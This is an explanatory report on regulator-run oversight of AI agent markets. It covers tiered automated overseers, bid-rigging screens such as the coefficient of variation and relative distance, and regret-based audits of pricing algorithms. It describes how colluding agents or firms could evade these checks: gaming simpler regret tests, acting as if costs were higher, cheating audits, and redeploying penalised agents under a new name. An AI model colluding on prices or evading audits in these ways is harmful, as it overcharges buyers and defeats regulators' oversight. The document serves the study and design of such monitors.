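# Regulator-run monitoring algorithms for markets of autonomous AI agents

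## Automated overseers and the markets they would watch

Regulators use software to look for cartels, rigged tenders and manipulated prices. An automated overseer is software that monitors market participants and flags, holds or stops conduct that looks harmful. Existing overseers monitor markets of people, firms and fairly simple trading programs. A newer proposal would use them to monitor AI agents, which have begun to set prices, bid and trade for their owners.

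The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) defines an AI agent as a system that can perceive its environment and act on it, often autonomously, to achieve specific goals. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the usual agent as a large language model, which generates text, plus a program that runs the model in a loop of planning a step, taking it and observing the result.

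An agent economy is a set of linked markets in which autonomous AI agents transact with one another on behalf of people or firms. The idea owes much to *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind. They expect that, unless something changes, a very large agent economy will emerge by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy, so a crash or fraud among agents would cost people real money.

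### A small agent economy, and why nobody could review a large one

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market of AI agents that Anthropic ran in its San Francisco office. In short interviews, 69 employees told Anthropic's model Claude what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each then got an agent with $100 to spend. For one week the agents posted offers on the office messaging system, haggled in ordinary English and closed deals without employees' approval. One seller's agent asked for about $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, citing the tyres and a faulty latch, and they settled on $65. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person. In a footnote, Anthropic adds that it does not think agents should operate this way in the real world.

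Three more copies of the market ran alongside the real one for research. In two of them, each participant's agent was randomly assigned either Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. The same bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. The sample was a small group of volunteers from one company, but the result suggests a problem for any regulator that relies on complaints, because people who cannot tell that they got a bad price are unlikely to report it.

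AI agents account for a tiny share of shopping so far. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, equal to about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments it handled over the same period a year earlier. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

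Sellers are further along in automation than buyers. Airlines, hotels and retailers have used pricing algorithms for decades, and the effects seem to show up in prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in markets with just two competitors. Margins rose where both stations had switched to pricing software and did not change where only one had. An overseer built today would therefore have sellers' algorithms to watch well before it had many shopping agents.

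A person could have read all 186 of the office deals, but human review quickly becomes impractical as volume grows. A reviewer who spent one minute on each deal would read 480 in an eight-hour day, while a market that closed a thousand deals a second would produce that many in about half a second. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that real-time human oversight will often be impossible. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when, on the usual account, automated trading programs set off a sudden collapse in share prices before anyone could intervene.

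More reviewers would not fix this, because some harms do not appear in any single transaction. Each price in a cartel can look ordinary, and the collusion shows in the relation among many prices from different firms. A firm can therefore inspect its own agent thoroughly and still know very little about the market the agent has joined. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that when agents deal across company boundaries, failures can arise from the interaction itself, which no single organisation's controls cover.

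### The tiered proposal

Tomašev and colleagues propose a system in which software does most of the monitoring and people handle the rest.

1. Automated overseers monitor market activity in real time. They enforce basic rules directly and flag anomalies that suggest fraud, manipulation or a risk to the whole system.
2. Flagged cases can go to automated adjudication systems, which may place a temporary hold on an account or a transaction while they gather the relevant data.
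3. Human experts review only the cases that are unusually complex, new or high in stakes.

All of this depends on two kinds of record. One is a tamper-proof ledger of every action an agent takes. Usually, each new entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry would break the chain after it. The other is a standard audit trail, in a format that both investigators and their software can read and use to trace a bad outcome back to its cause.

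Suppose a seller's agent starts taking payments and cancelling the orders a moment later. An overseer flags the unusual cancellation rate, and an adjudication system freezes the account and pulls its records. If the owner blames a failed supplier and there is no similar past case, a human expert decides. The design suits this case because there is a particular account to freeze, but it suits collusion less well. When forty agents have drifted to the same high price, no single sale is the harmful one, and holding all their sales would mainly stop buyers from getting the goods.

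The paper is also not quite consistent about when a hold may happen. Its main description leaves holds to the adjudication systems, but its list of recommendations drops those systems as a separate tier and has automated protocols freeze an agent or quarantine a transaction immediately upon detection. Under the recommendations, an innocent trader would have no second check between the flag and the freeze.

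The proposal leaves open who would operate the tiers. A marketplace, an industry body and a government agency would each bring different data and interests to the job. It also leaves open how to test the tiers, offering only pilot programmes in regulatory sandboxes. These are supervised, small-scale trials, such as an agent market that manages a university's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles.

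*Distributional AGI Safety*, a follow-up by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), calls for several independent bodies with authority to investigate and intervene, for certified human overseers, and for AI judges that independent bodies supply and strictly assess. It warns that anyone who took control of the central oversight machinery could switch it off or use it as a weapon. But it sets no error rate that an AI judge would have to meet, so it is unclear how strict the assessment would be.

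### Four things an overseer may do

Talk of "AI oversight" tends to run together four activities that need different evidence and do different amounts of damage when they go wrong.

Screening a market means searching its prices, bids or trades for patterns that suggest collusion or manipulation. A regulator can often do this without the firms' help. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses data analysis and AI to screen public procurement for bid rigging, according to its *AI and collusion* (2026). An alert from a screen is a reason to look further, not a finding of guilt.

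Auditing an algorithm means testing the pricing or trading software itself, using its logs, its code or its responses to set inputs. The auditor needs either the firm's cooperation or a legal power to demand access. Language models are harder to audit because a small change in the wording of an instruction can change the prices they set. The CMA therefore advises firms that a traditional audit might not be enough and suggests stress-testing the prompts as well.

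A hold temporarily stops a transaction. Tomašev and colleagues describe a graded set of circuit breakers, which would start with higher fees or slower access for particular agents and end with a pause on all non-essential activity. A hold must be fast to be useful, so it comes before anyone has proved anything.

A penalty permanently takes away money or access. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites the €2.93 billion fine that the European Commission imposed on a group of truck makers in 2016. For agents, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a deposit that an agent automatically forfeits if an independent AI overseer verifies that the agent acted maliciously or negligently. Idowu and colleagues see two obstacles to such penalties. Investigators may be unable to trace a collusive outcome to anything specific inside a trained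 model, and a developer could alter 1% of a penalised agent's parameters and redeploy it under a new name with a clean record.

In human markets, these activities usually happen in sequence. Idowu and colleagues describe monitoring that produces red flags, followed by a deeper forensic review once the flagged patterns cross a threshold of evidence. An automated forfeit would combine the whole sequence into one step, without involving a court.

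### Collusion with and without an agreement

Sellers collude explicitly when they agree, through meetings, messages or written terms, to keep prices up. In tacit collusion, prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement or communication, as each seller watches the others and adjusts.

Either of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road could win customers from the other by cutting its price by two cents. But the rival would see the new price and match it within the hour, and both would then sell about as much as before for less money, so neither cuts. Sellers can best keep prices up this way when there are few of them, they compete repeatedly, they can see each other's prices and punish a cut, and new competitors find it hard to enter.

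In most countries the law forbids explicit agreements to collude but not tacit collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) quotes the economist Joseph Harrington, who explains that tacit collusion is not desirable, but it is "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for it. A court would have to order a gas station owner to ignore the price across the road, which even competitive sellers take into account.

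The rule caused fewer problems when sellers were people, who often have to talk to coordinate and who leave emails and witnesses behind. Learning algorithms may coordinate without communicating or leaving such evidence. In well-known simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, pricing algorithms learned by trial and error to punish price cuts and reward high prices. As *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) points out, nobody had supplied that scheme as an input or written it into the code. An investigator looking for an agreement at a firm that used such an algorithm would find no message to a rival, no incriminating instruction and perhaps no employee who intended the result.

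The CMA discusses a range of cases involving algorithms, some of which the law already covers. In 2016 it found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement, which is ordinary explicit collusion. Rivals who pass sensitive information through a shared algorithm provider can also break UK law. The law is harder to apply to software that merely reacts to rivals in a predictable way, and hardest to apply to systems that learn to coordinate when their owners told them only to seek profit.

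*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* disputes that this last group is tacit. It argues that algorithms reach collusive prices only if someone has set their parameters to match, and that whoever did so has colluded explicitly. If that is right, existing law covers more conduct than it seems to. An enforcer would still have to show that the matching was deliberate, and firms that bought the same product with the same default settings would have an innocent explanation. The OECD suggests that authorities may need to examine a firm's design choices and its supervision of the software, rather than rely solely on evidence of explicit intent.

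UK law also provides for market investigations, in which the CMA may be able to remedy coordination without proving that the firms reached any understanding. The same alert could therefore be very useful to an authority with this power and of very little use to one that can act only against agreements.

### Measuring collusion, and measuring the overseer

Researchers often express the degree of collusion as an index:

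collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index equals 0 when sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 when they earn what a single monopolist would. Competitive profit here usually means profit at the equilibrium of a single round of the pricing game, where no seller could gain by changing its own price alone. If a seller would earn $40,000 a month under competition and $60,000 under monopoly pricing, and actually averages $55,000, the index is 15,000 / 20,000, or 0.75.

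A regulator has to estimate both benchmarks from costs and demand, whereas an experimenter running a simulation knows them exactly. The index is sensitive to errors in those estimates. If the competitive profit in the example were $50,000, the same earnings would give an index of 0.5. A high value also does not show how the prices arose, so it cannot distinguish an explicit cartel from a tacit one.

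Four further measures help assess the overseer itself. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are violations. Recall is the share of violations that the overseer flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are violations. When the base rate is low, even an overseer with a small false-positive rate can produce mostly false alerts.

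How much error is tolerable depends on what follows an alert. Low precision in a screen wastes some of the investigators' time, but in a system that freezes accounts it immediately harms honest traders. Recall is the hardest of these figures to estimate in a real market, because nobody knows how many cartels went undetected.

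## How bid and price data can point to collusion

Screens use price data to detect possible collusion, since buyers can see a cartel's prices even when its agreement is secret. Most of the research concerns bid rigging because public buyers keep records of their tenders. In bid rigging, the bidders for a contract agree on who will win and at what price.

Harrington and Imhof give two reasons why a screen can work in *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*. First, collusion has to change how prices come about, or it would not be profitable. Second, running a cartel raises practical problems that push its members into conduct that competitors would have little reason for. Members can disguise some of this conduct, but doing so reduces their profit.

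### Prone markets and suspicious conduct

A structural screen looks for markets in which a cartel could easily form. Its warning signs include few sellers and high barriers to entry, which also favour tacit collusion, as well as near-identical products, steady demand and spare capacity. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) adds competitors that share owners or board members.

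Harrington and Imhof are pessimistic about structural screens. In a market with two firms, identical products and stable demand, such a screen would rate a cartel as very likely, yet they think that probably only a small fraction of these markets have one. Nobody knows enough about what leads firms to collude to identify which markets those are.

A behavioural screen examines what firms did, using their bids, prices or market shares. Finding an existing cartel this way is easier than predicting one. But the OECD notes that behavioural screens are more likely to miss cartels in settings they were not designed for. An authority can combine the two approaches by choosing markets with a structural screen and then examining conduct within them. If cartels are more common in the chosen markets, a larger share of the alerts will be genuine.

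### What a cartel has to do

Bid riggers have to agree on who will win each contract. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) describes how road builders chose winners in the Swiss region of See-Gaster. The firms met once or twice a month and kept a table of upcoming contracts. Each firm put one star beside a contract it wanted and two beside a contract it wanted badly, and the cartel considered fairness when dividing the work. In the canton of Ticino, road builders kept a priority list, updated weekly, that put firms with little recent work at the top. Arrangements like these can produce a rotation of winners or nearly constant market shares.

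The cartel then has to make sure the chosen firm wins. The other members can stay away, which leaves an unusually short list of bidders, or they can submit cover bids, which are deliberately too high. In See-Gaster the cover bids were generally at least 2–3% above the winner's. Members also have a reason not to bid much higher, since they will face the same buyer again and do not want to look expensive. The result is a lone low bid with the others bunched some way above it. Aaltio, Buri and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in two Nordic asphalt cartels.

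Cartel members also have to maintain the agreed price. A competitive firm changes its price whenever doing so is profitable, but a cartel member needs the others to agree, and any change could start a dispute. So a cartel's price often stays the same while costs change. Urethane prices, for example, stayed very stable under a cartel although the cost of the main input fluctuated widely.

The theory behind this last pattern is less settled. Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2017) discuss two models in *Screening for Bid-rigging*. In one, firms cannot verify each other's costs, so they keep prices rigid because prices that followed reported costs would tempt them to lie. In the other, the cartel smooths its prices to avoid making buyers suspicious. The authors do not think theory fully explains the link, and the evidence they review is mixed. One group of researchers found that prices varied less under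 the cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, but could not confirm the pattern for citric acid.

### Markers, breaks and anomalies

Harrington and Imhof sort the traces of collusion in bid and price data into markers, structural breaks and anomalies. A collusive marker is a pattern that fits collusion better than it fits competition. Their example comes from a frozen perch cartel. The coefficient of variation of the price, which measures its spread relative to its average, was 0.022 in the cartel years and 0.095 afterwards. Costs also varied less in the cartel years (0.158 against 0.221), but that difference is much too small to explain the fourfold difference in price variation.

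A structural break is an abrupt change in how prices are set, which may mean that a cartel has formed, collapsed or been interrupted. Despite the name, looking for structural breaks is a kind of behavioural screening. While a cartel was operating, the price that Mexico's largest public health provider paid for insulin stayed high and steady from one tender to the next. When the cartel collapsed, the price suddenly became much lower and more variable, a change that is visible in a simple graph. Harrington and Imhof think a cartel's collapse is easier to detect than its formation, because a new cartel can raise prices gradually while a collapsing one no longer controls them.

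An anomaly is a pattern that competition cannot easily explain. In data on thousands of government contracts, mostly for construction, bids were most often about 2% above the lowest rival bid, yet hardly any were very close to it, either above or below. A competitive bidder who knew about this gap could raise its bid slightly, still win almost every tender it would have won before, and earn more from each. Profit-seeking bidders would therefore tend to close the gap. A cartel easily explains it, because cover bidders avoid bidding close to the chosen winner.

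An anomaly can also expose a cartel that the usual markers miss. Some Ohio dairies bid lower prices for school milk in districts farther from their plants, even though delivery there cost more, because they colluded close to home and competed farther away. The coefficient of variation should be lower under collusion, but when Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025) calculated it for this cartel in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, it averaged 0.055 in the collusive tenders and 0.050 in the competitive ones.

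### Two measures, worked on two tenders

Screens for bid rigging often rely on two measures:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of all bids / mean of all bids

relative distance = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) / standard deviation of the losing bids

The standard deviation measures how far the bids typically lie from their mean. Calculating it means squaring each bid's distance from the mean, adding up the squares, dividing the total by one less than the number of bids and taking the square root. The table shows both measures for two invented tenders, with bids in thousands of euros.

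| | Tender A | Tender B |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | 92, 100, 109, 118 | 100, 104, 105, 106 |
| Mean of all bids | 104.75 | 103.75 |
| Standard deviation of all bids | 11.24 | 2.63 |
| Coefficient of variation | 10.7% | 2.5% |
| Gap between the two lowest bids | 8 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of the losing bids | 9 | 1 |
| Relative distance | 0.89 | 4 |

The gap in tender B is half the gap in tender A in money, but it stands out because the losing bids are so close together. Under an early Swiss rule of thumb reported by Wallimann and colleagues, a tender was conspicuous if its coefficient of variation was below 6% and its relative distance was above 1. Tender B meets both conditions and tender A meets neither. Real cases can look just as stark. In one rigged tender that Harrington and Imhof reproduce, the winner was 36,800 below the next bid, while neighbouring losing bids were only 3,561 to 6,141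 apart, giving a relative distance of 4.97.

Neither measure depends on the price level. If a cartel added 30% to every bid in tender A, both figures would stay the same. The Swiss competition authority relied on this when it disguised the bids in case data it released to researchers. It multiplied them by a factor between 1 and 1.2, which did not affect the screens. To see whether buyers are overpaying, an overseer needs other data, such as prices in similar markets.

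A cut-off that works in one country can also fail in another. Harrington and Imhof give typical coefficients of variation for groups of three firms. The figure was 3.19% for competing groups in Japan, slightly below the 3.38% for colluding groups in Switzerland, and 10.13% for colluding groups in Italy. Collusion lowered the figure in all three countries, but a cut-off of 6% would have flagged the typical competing group in Japan and cleared the typical colluding group in Italy.

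Rigged and honest tenders can look alike within a single market too. In the Finnish road-building data of Imhof and colleagues, a quarter of the competitive tenders had a relative distance above 1.06, while more than half of the collusive ones were below 1. The Swiss authority acknowledges this problem in its note for the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022), and becomes suspicious only when bids depart repeatedly from the competitive pattern, not when a single tender looks odd.

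### Innocent causes

Honest bidders could easily have produced tender B. Suppose the job includes specialised drilling. Three firms get the same quote from the only drilling subcontractor in the area, and the fourth has its own crew. Without any contact between the firms, the three bid 104, 105 and 106, and the fourth bids 100.

Common input costs can have a similar effect. If all firms pay the same market price for asphalt, and asphalt accounts for 80 of every 100 euros a job costs, a firm that is 10% cheaper at everything else saves only 2 euros. Standard designs narrow the range of bids further, because firms that price the same list of materials and quantities have fewer reasons to arrive at different totals.

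Other markers have ordinary explanations too. The OECD's list of warning signs includes winners who repeatedly subcontract work to the losing bidders, which can be a way to pay them off. In a trade with few specialists, though, the losers may be the only firms able to do the work. Prices that rise and fall together may reflect a cartel, tacit collusion or coincidence. A structural break may follow a jump in input prices or the arrival of a new competitor.

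Some of these explanations are easy to check. Harrington and Imhof argue that an investigator should not find it hard to identify a change in costs or demand that was large enough to cause a big swing in prices. A firm's internal costs are harder to check. An authority could use them to test whether bids follow costs, as competitive bids should, but Oderbolz, Rutz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Bid Rigging* that firms usually treat these figures as business secrets. They also warn that what looks conspicuous in one market may be normal competition in another, so whoever reads the alerts needs to know the market.

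### The data each marker needs

Both measures in the worked example need the losing bids, which many records leave out. Imhof, Karagök and Rutz began with a Swiss canton's annual statistics, which gave only the winner and the price of each contract. They took the losing bids from the official records of tender openings, which the canton could supply for 282 of roughly 400 road contracts. According to the OECD, some national procurement platforms record only winning bids.

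| Marker | Suspicious pattern | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | Low | Every bid in the tender |
| Relative distance | High | Every bid, with at least two losing bids |
| Rotation of winners | Firms take turns | Names of bidders and winners, and dates, over many tenders |
| Withheld bids | Likely bidders stay away | Bidders' names, plus a list of firms able to do the work |
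| Payment through subcontracts | Winners hire losers | Names and shares of subcontractors |
| Rigid prices | Prices ignore costs | Prices over time, plus input costs |

Small tenders are hard to screen even when the records are complete. With two bids there is only one losing bid, so the relative distance cannot be calculated. If a cartel works only by keeping members from bidding, the remaining bids may look normal, and Imhof and colleagues think such a cartel would be difficult or impossible to detect from the spread of bids. Shops and petrol stations post prices instead of bidding, so screens there have no losing bids and must rely on how prices change over time or compare with prices elsewhere.

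### Which markers carry over to AI agents

The two formulas use only numbers, so they can be applied unchanged to bids from software, but the results would be harder to interpret. Suppose four builders each have an agent price a road contract, and all four agents run on the same language model and use the same database of material costs. Their bids could easily fall within 2% of one another without any coordination. Human bidders may share a subcontractor or a price list, but these four builders would also share the model that estimates the price.

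Agents built on the same model could also produce some anomalies that look like collusion. Nasdaq dealers once avoided quotes ending in odd eighths of a dollar, which turned out to be a simple rule for keeping their margins wide. The agents might all avoid certain prices only because they learned the same rounding habits in training.

Agents could also collude without leaving the familiar traces. Human cartels tend to hold prices steady because every change requires members to consult each other. Software can adjust prices in seconds, so a collusive price could follow costs closely and still be too high. Agents that coordinated exactly would also not need a safety margin of 2–3% between the winning bid and the cover bids, because a difference of one cent would be enough.

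Comparing price levels with those in similar markets should carry over better, because it does not depend on how sellers coordinate. Looking for breaks should work too, especially where records show when a firm adopted its pricing software, but an update to a popular model could shift many sellers' prices on the same day without collusion. The missing-bids argument should also hold in principle, since it depends on what is profitable and not on how bidders communicate. But it assumes that bidders are good at seeking profit, which may not be true of every agent. Structural screens would probably help least, because many agent markets would have both visible prices and constant repeat dealing, which are warning signs in human markets.

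Even where there were no meetings or messages, there may be a record of which model each agent used, what data it consulted and what instructions it had. An investigator could give the four builders' agents separate cost databases and run the tender again. If the bids then spread out, the shared data probably caused the clustering. This would not rule out collusion if the builders had been feeding their own confidential prices into the shared database, because the database could itself be the means of collusion.

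## Testing a pricing algorithm for collusion

When a manager sets prices, the plan behind them exists only in the manager's head, so courts look for an agreement instead. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argues that software removes this obstacle. A pricing program contains the rule that sets the price, so an investigator can in principle examine the rule directly. This is a reason to audit a seller's pricing software as well as screen its market.

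### Banning certain pricing rules

Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping its price up and punish it for cutting it. High prices alone do not meet the definition, since a government price floor can also produce them. He proposes a flat ban on pricing algorithms with certain properties that support prices above the competitive level. A firm that used such an algorithm would break the law even if it had never made an agreement with a rival.

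Suppose two sellers can each charge either a high or a low price. An algorithm punishes price cuts if it charges the high price until its rival cuts, then switches to the low price. In a market this simple, the ban could cover every algorithm whose price depends on the rival's past prices. Harrington does not suggest that rule for real markets, where competitive sellers also track their rivals' prices, for example to estimate their own demand.

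A useful ban has to catch many collusive algorithms and few competitive ones. Harrington measures this with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability that the ban covers a collusive algorithm / probability that it covers a competitive one

A ban that covered 80% of collusive algorithms and 4% of competitive ones would have a ratio of 20. Harrington's first impression is that a high ratio is achievable, because the features that make pricing software useful, such as better demand estimates and quick reactions to changes in stock, are not the ones used to punish rivals. To test this, researchers would simulate markets until some ended in collusion and others in competition, and look for properties that only the collusive algorithms had. They would then forbid those properties, rerun the simulations and see whether high prices became rarer without distorting competitive prices.

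An auditor could look for a forbidden property by reading a pricing algorithm's code. This may work for Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that stores a value for each price in each situation, because the stored values show which price the program would choose. Auditors can learn very little from a neural network's code, so Harrington expects them to rely mostly on test inputs. They could hold costs and demand fixed, change only the rival's last price, and record how the algorithm responds.

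A test can cover only a small part of the possible inputs, and a learning algorithm keeps changing afterward. In simulations that Harrington cites, Q-learning sellers that started out competitive took 165,000 rounds on average to learn to collude, or about 115 days if they set one price a minute. A test on launch day would have found no collusion. A firm could also cheat on the test, as Volkswagen did with cars that ran cleaner during emissions tests. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give this risk as one reason to audit what an algorithm did in the market instead.

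### Profit left unclaimed

The audit tests whether a seller competed, not whether it colluded, because competition is easier to define, as Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. A seller competes by choosing the prices that earn it the most, given what rivals are charging. Collusion is hard to define from conduct because a seller that posts a high price in the hope that others will follow can look exactly like one that does not know what to charge.

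Suppose two sellers have unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and buyers value each product at between 0 and 1. Under competition, the sellers charge about 0.50 and 0.55. They would earn more in total at 0.60 and 0.66, but at those prices either seller could earn more by undercutting the other. A seller that keeps charging the high price gives up that extra profit each round. The audit measures this loss as regret, the profit a seller gave up by not charging a better price in the conditions it faced.

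The exact measure is calibrated regret:

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) · xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) · xₜ(pₜ)]

Here pₜ is the price in round t, c is the unit cost, and T is the number of rounds. xₜ(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold at price p in round t if rivals' prices had stayed the same. σ is a replacement rule, such as "charge 8 whenever you charged 10, and leave 12 alone". Calibrated regret is the extra profit per round the seller would have made under the best replacement rule. If an algorithm picks prices at random, the audit averages over the prices it might have picked. A competitive seller may have some regret while it learns, but its regret should shrink towards zero.

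A simpler measure would compare the seller's profit with that of the best single price. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could pass such a test. In their example, the seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned more, so the simpler measure shows no regret. But the seller would have earned more by replacing 0.66 with 0.60, which calibrated regret detects.

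This kind of evasion does not require private information. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market in which one seller steers another into charging too much in a large share of the rounds. Both earn more than they would under competition, and both would pass the simpler test.

Sellers can respond to shared information and still pass a test based on calibrated regret. For example, hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays, provided each hotel's weekday price is its best one for weekdays.

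### One sales record, two verdicts

Suppose a seller can charge only 8 or 10. It charges 10 and sells 50 units, but it would have sold 90 units at a price of 8. Whether it has any regret depends on its unit cost.

| Unit cost | Profit at 10 | Profit at 8 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 360 | 60 |
| 5 | 250 | 270 | 20 |
| 5.50 | 225 | 225 | 0 |
| 6 | 200 | 180 | 0 |

The sales record is identical whether the seller's cost is 4 or 6. If the cost is 4, the seller gave up 60 in profit by not cutting its price, which is what a cartel member would do. If the cost is 6, a cut would have reduced its profit by 20, so the seller had an ordinary business reason to charge 10.

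A regulator often knows only a range for the seller's cost. Hartline and colleagues resolve this uncertainty in the seller's favor by using the cost in the range that produces the least regret. If the regulator can establish that the cost is between 3 and 5, the lowest possible regret is 20, and the seller's pricing needs an explanation. If the range is 3 to 7, the lowest regret is zero and the seller passes, even if its true cost is 4.

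### What the seller must log

For each round, the audit needs the probability the algorithm gave each possible price, the price it posted and the quantity it sold. It does not need the algorithm's code or rivals' prices. Hartline and colleagues suggest that a seller could use cryptography to prove that it drew its prices from the stated probabilities.

The example above assumed we knew the sales at a price of 8. In a real market, nobody sees what a seller would have sold at a price it did not charge, so the audit estimates those sales from the rounds in which the algorithm picked 8. Suppose the algorithm picks 8 at random in one round out of ten and sells 90 units in that round. The auditor divides 90 by the probability of 0.1, which gives 900, and enters zero for the other nine rounds. The average over the ten rounds is 90, the correct estimate of sales at 8.

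The test works only if the algorithm varies its prices. If a seller never charged a price of 8, there is no evidence of what that price would have earned. The 2024 audit therefore requires the algorithm to give every available price some minimum probability in every round. A firm can adapt existing software to meet this requirement by having it post a random price in a small share of rounds.

The amount of data that is certain to be enough follows from a formula:

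rounds = 2 · ln(2k²/α) · (k · p̄ / r)² · (1/π + 1)²

In the formula, k is the number of available prices, p̄ is the highest price, r is the target level of regret, α is the accepted chance of error and π is the minimum probability of each price. The formula assumes sales of at most one unit per round. After the number of rounds it gives, a seller whose true regret is at most r will very probably pass, and a seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost will very probably fail.

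With ten prices, a target of 5% of the highest price, a 5% chance of error and a minimum probability of 2%, the formula gives about 1.7 billion rounds. A seller that set a new price every second would need 55 years to complete them. Fewer rounds might be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the audit is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

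### Prices the seller never tried

Many honest firms would fail the requirement to use every price, because a shop may prefer 2.99 to 3.00 or avoid the number 13. The 2025 paper drops the requirement and instead tests pessimistic regret, the highest regret consistent with the data.

1. The auditor estimates sales at each price the algorithm sometimes used, as before. For an unused price, the auditor assumes the same sales as at the nearest lower price that the algorithm did use, because raising a price should not increase sales. If there is no such price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought.
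2. For each price the seller charged, the auditor finds the replacement that would have added the most profit, and adds up these gains.
3. The auditor repeats the calculation across the range of plausible costs and keeps the lowest result.
4. The seller passes if this result, plus a margin for statistical error, is no more than twice the target.

If the seller with a cost of 6 could also have charged 9 but never did, the auditor has to assume that it would have sold 90 units at 9, as many as at a price of 8. That would have earned 270 against the 200 the seller made at 10, a pessimistic regret of 70. If the seller occasionally tries 9 and sells only 66 units, the profit at 9 falls to 198 and the regret disappears. The seller can still avoid some prices, but it has to show that they would not have earned more. Hartline and colleagues prove that no other method can pass more sellers while still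 reliably failing those whose regret does not fade.

### A colluding seller that passes

The same paper tests how much imprecise knowledge of costs matters. Two Q-learning sellers, again with costs of 0.10 and 0.20, chose among 19 prices for a million rounds in each of 100 runs. Most runs ended with prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive equilibrium. The sellers' profits were 6–7% above the competitive level.

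The audit estimated the first seller's regret at about 0.012 using its true cost of 0.10, but at only about 0.003 using an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, a regulator that knew the true cost would flag the seller, while one that considered 0.30 plausible would clear it. The seller's software ran with the correct cost throughout, but it settled on prices that would have been competitive for a producer with higher costs.

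This comparison leaves out the margin for error. Under the paper's formula, the margin at 95% confidence would be about 150 after a million rounds, in a market where no price exceeds 0.95, so every seller in the experiment would have failed the full audit, however competitively it behaved. The finding about costs still holds, because the researchers also calculated regret from the true demand, and that regret was also much lower at a cost of 0.25 than at 0.10. But the experiment does not show that the full audit can distinguish sellers that should pass from those that should fail with a million rounds of data.

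Hartline and colleagues conclude that regulators should investigate what costs are reasonable in the market before they rely on a passing result. They also suggest that regulators could require suppliers of pricing software to log the costs their customers enter. The logs would help when customers are honest, but a firm could enter a false cost.

### Objections to the regret audit

A low-regret seller may still charge high prices. Hartline and colleagues accept that sellers could pass the test by acting as if their costs were higher, or by ignoring information that would have led them to cut prices. They reply that courts already tolerate this from human sellers, whose minds they cannot read. That is a reasonable answer about legal consistency, but buyers would still pay the higher prices.

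A regulator also learns little about the market from one seller passing the test. If a seller's rivals charge too much, its best response may be to charge a lot as well. Prices approach a competitive equilibrium only if every seller has low regret at its true cost, so a regulator would have to audit all of them. Even then, prices can be well above cost, as in the earlier example where the seller's competitive price was 0.50 and its cost was 0.10.

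An honest seller may fail the audit because its pricing algorithm is bad. According to the 2025 paper, a firm has little legitimate reason to use a bad algorithm, since firms adopt pricing software to make money and can easily get software that does this well. This argument is less convincing when an honest seller fails because the audit assumes that its cost never changes. For example, a seller's cost might be 4 in half the rounds and 6 in the rest, with sales of 90 at a price of 8, 66 at 9 and 50 at 10. The seller correctly charges 8 when its cost is 4 and 10 when its cost is 6. An auditor who assumes a single cost will find an average regret of at least 5 per round, whatever that cost is. A petrol station that pays a new wholesale price every day could have this problem.

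Logging also burdens firms, though Hartline and colleagues argue that the burden is small because firms keep their code private and can add the random prices with little loss of profit. Storing the log is cheap, but the random prices may be expensive. In the calculation that led to 1.7 billion rounds, each of ten prices needs a probability of at least 2%, so up to a fifth of all rounds would have a random price. Lowering the minimum to 1% would halve that share but roughly quadruple the data needed. The 2025 version eases the burden by letting sellers leave out prices, but the prices they use still need enough random variation.

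### Mapping how algorithms respond

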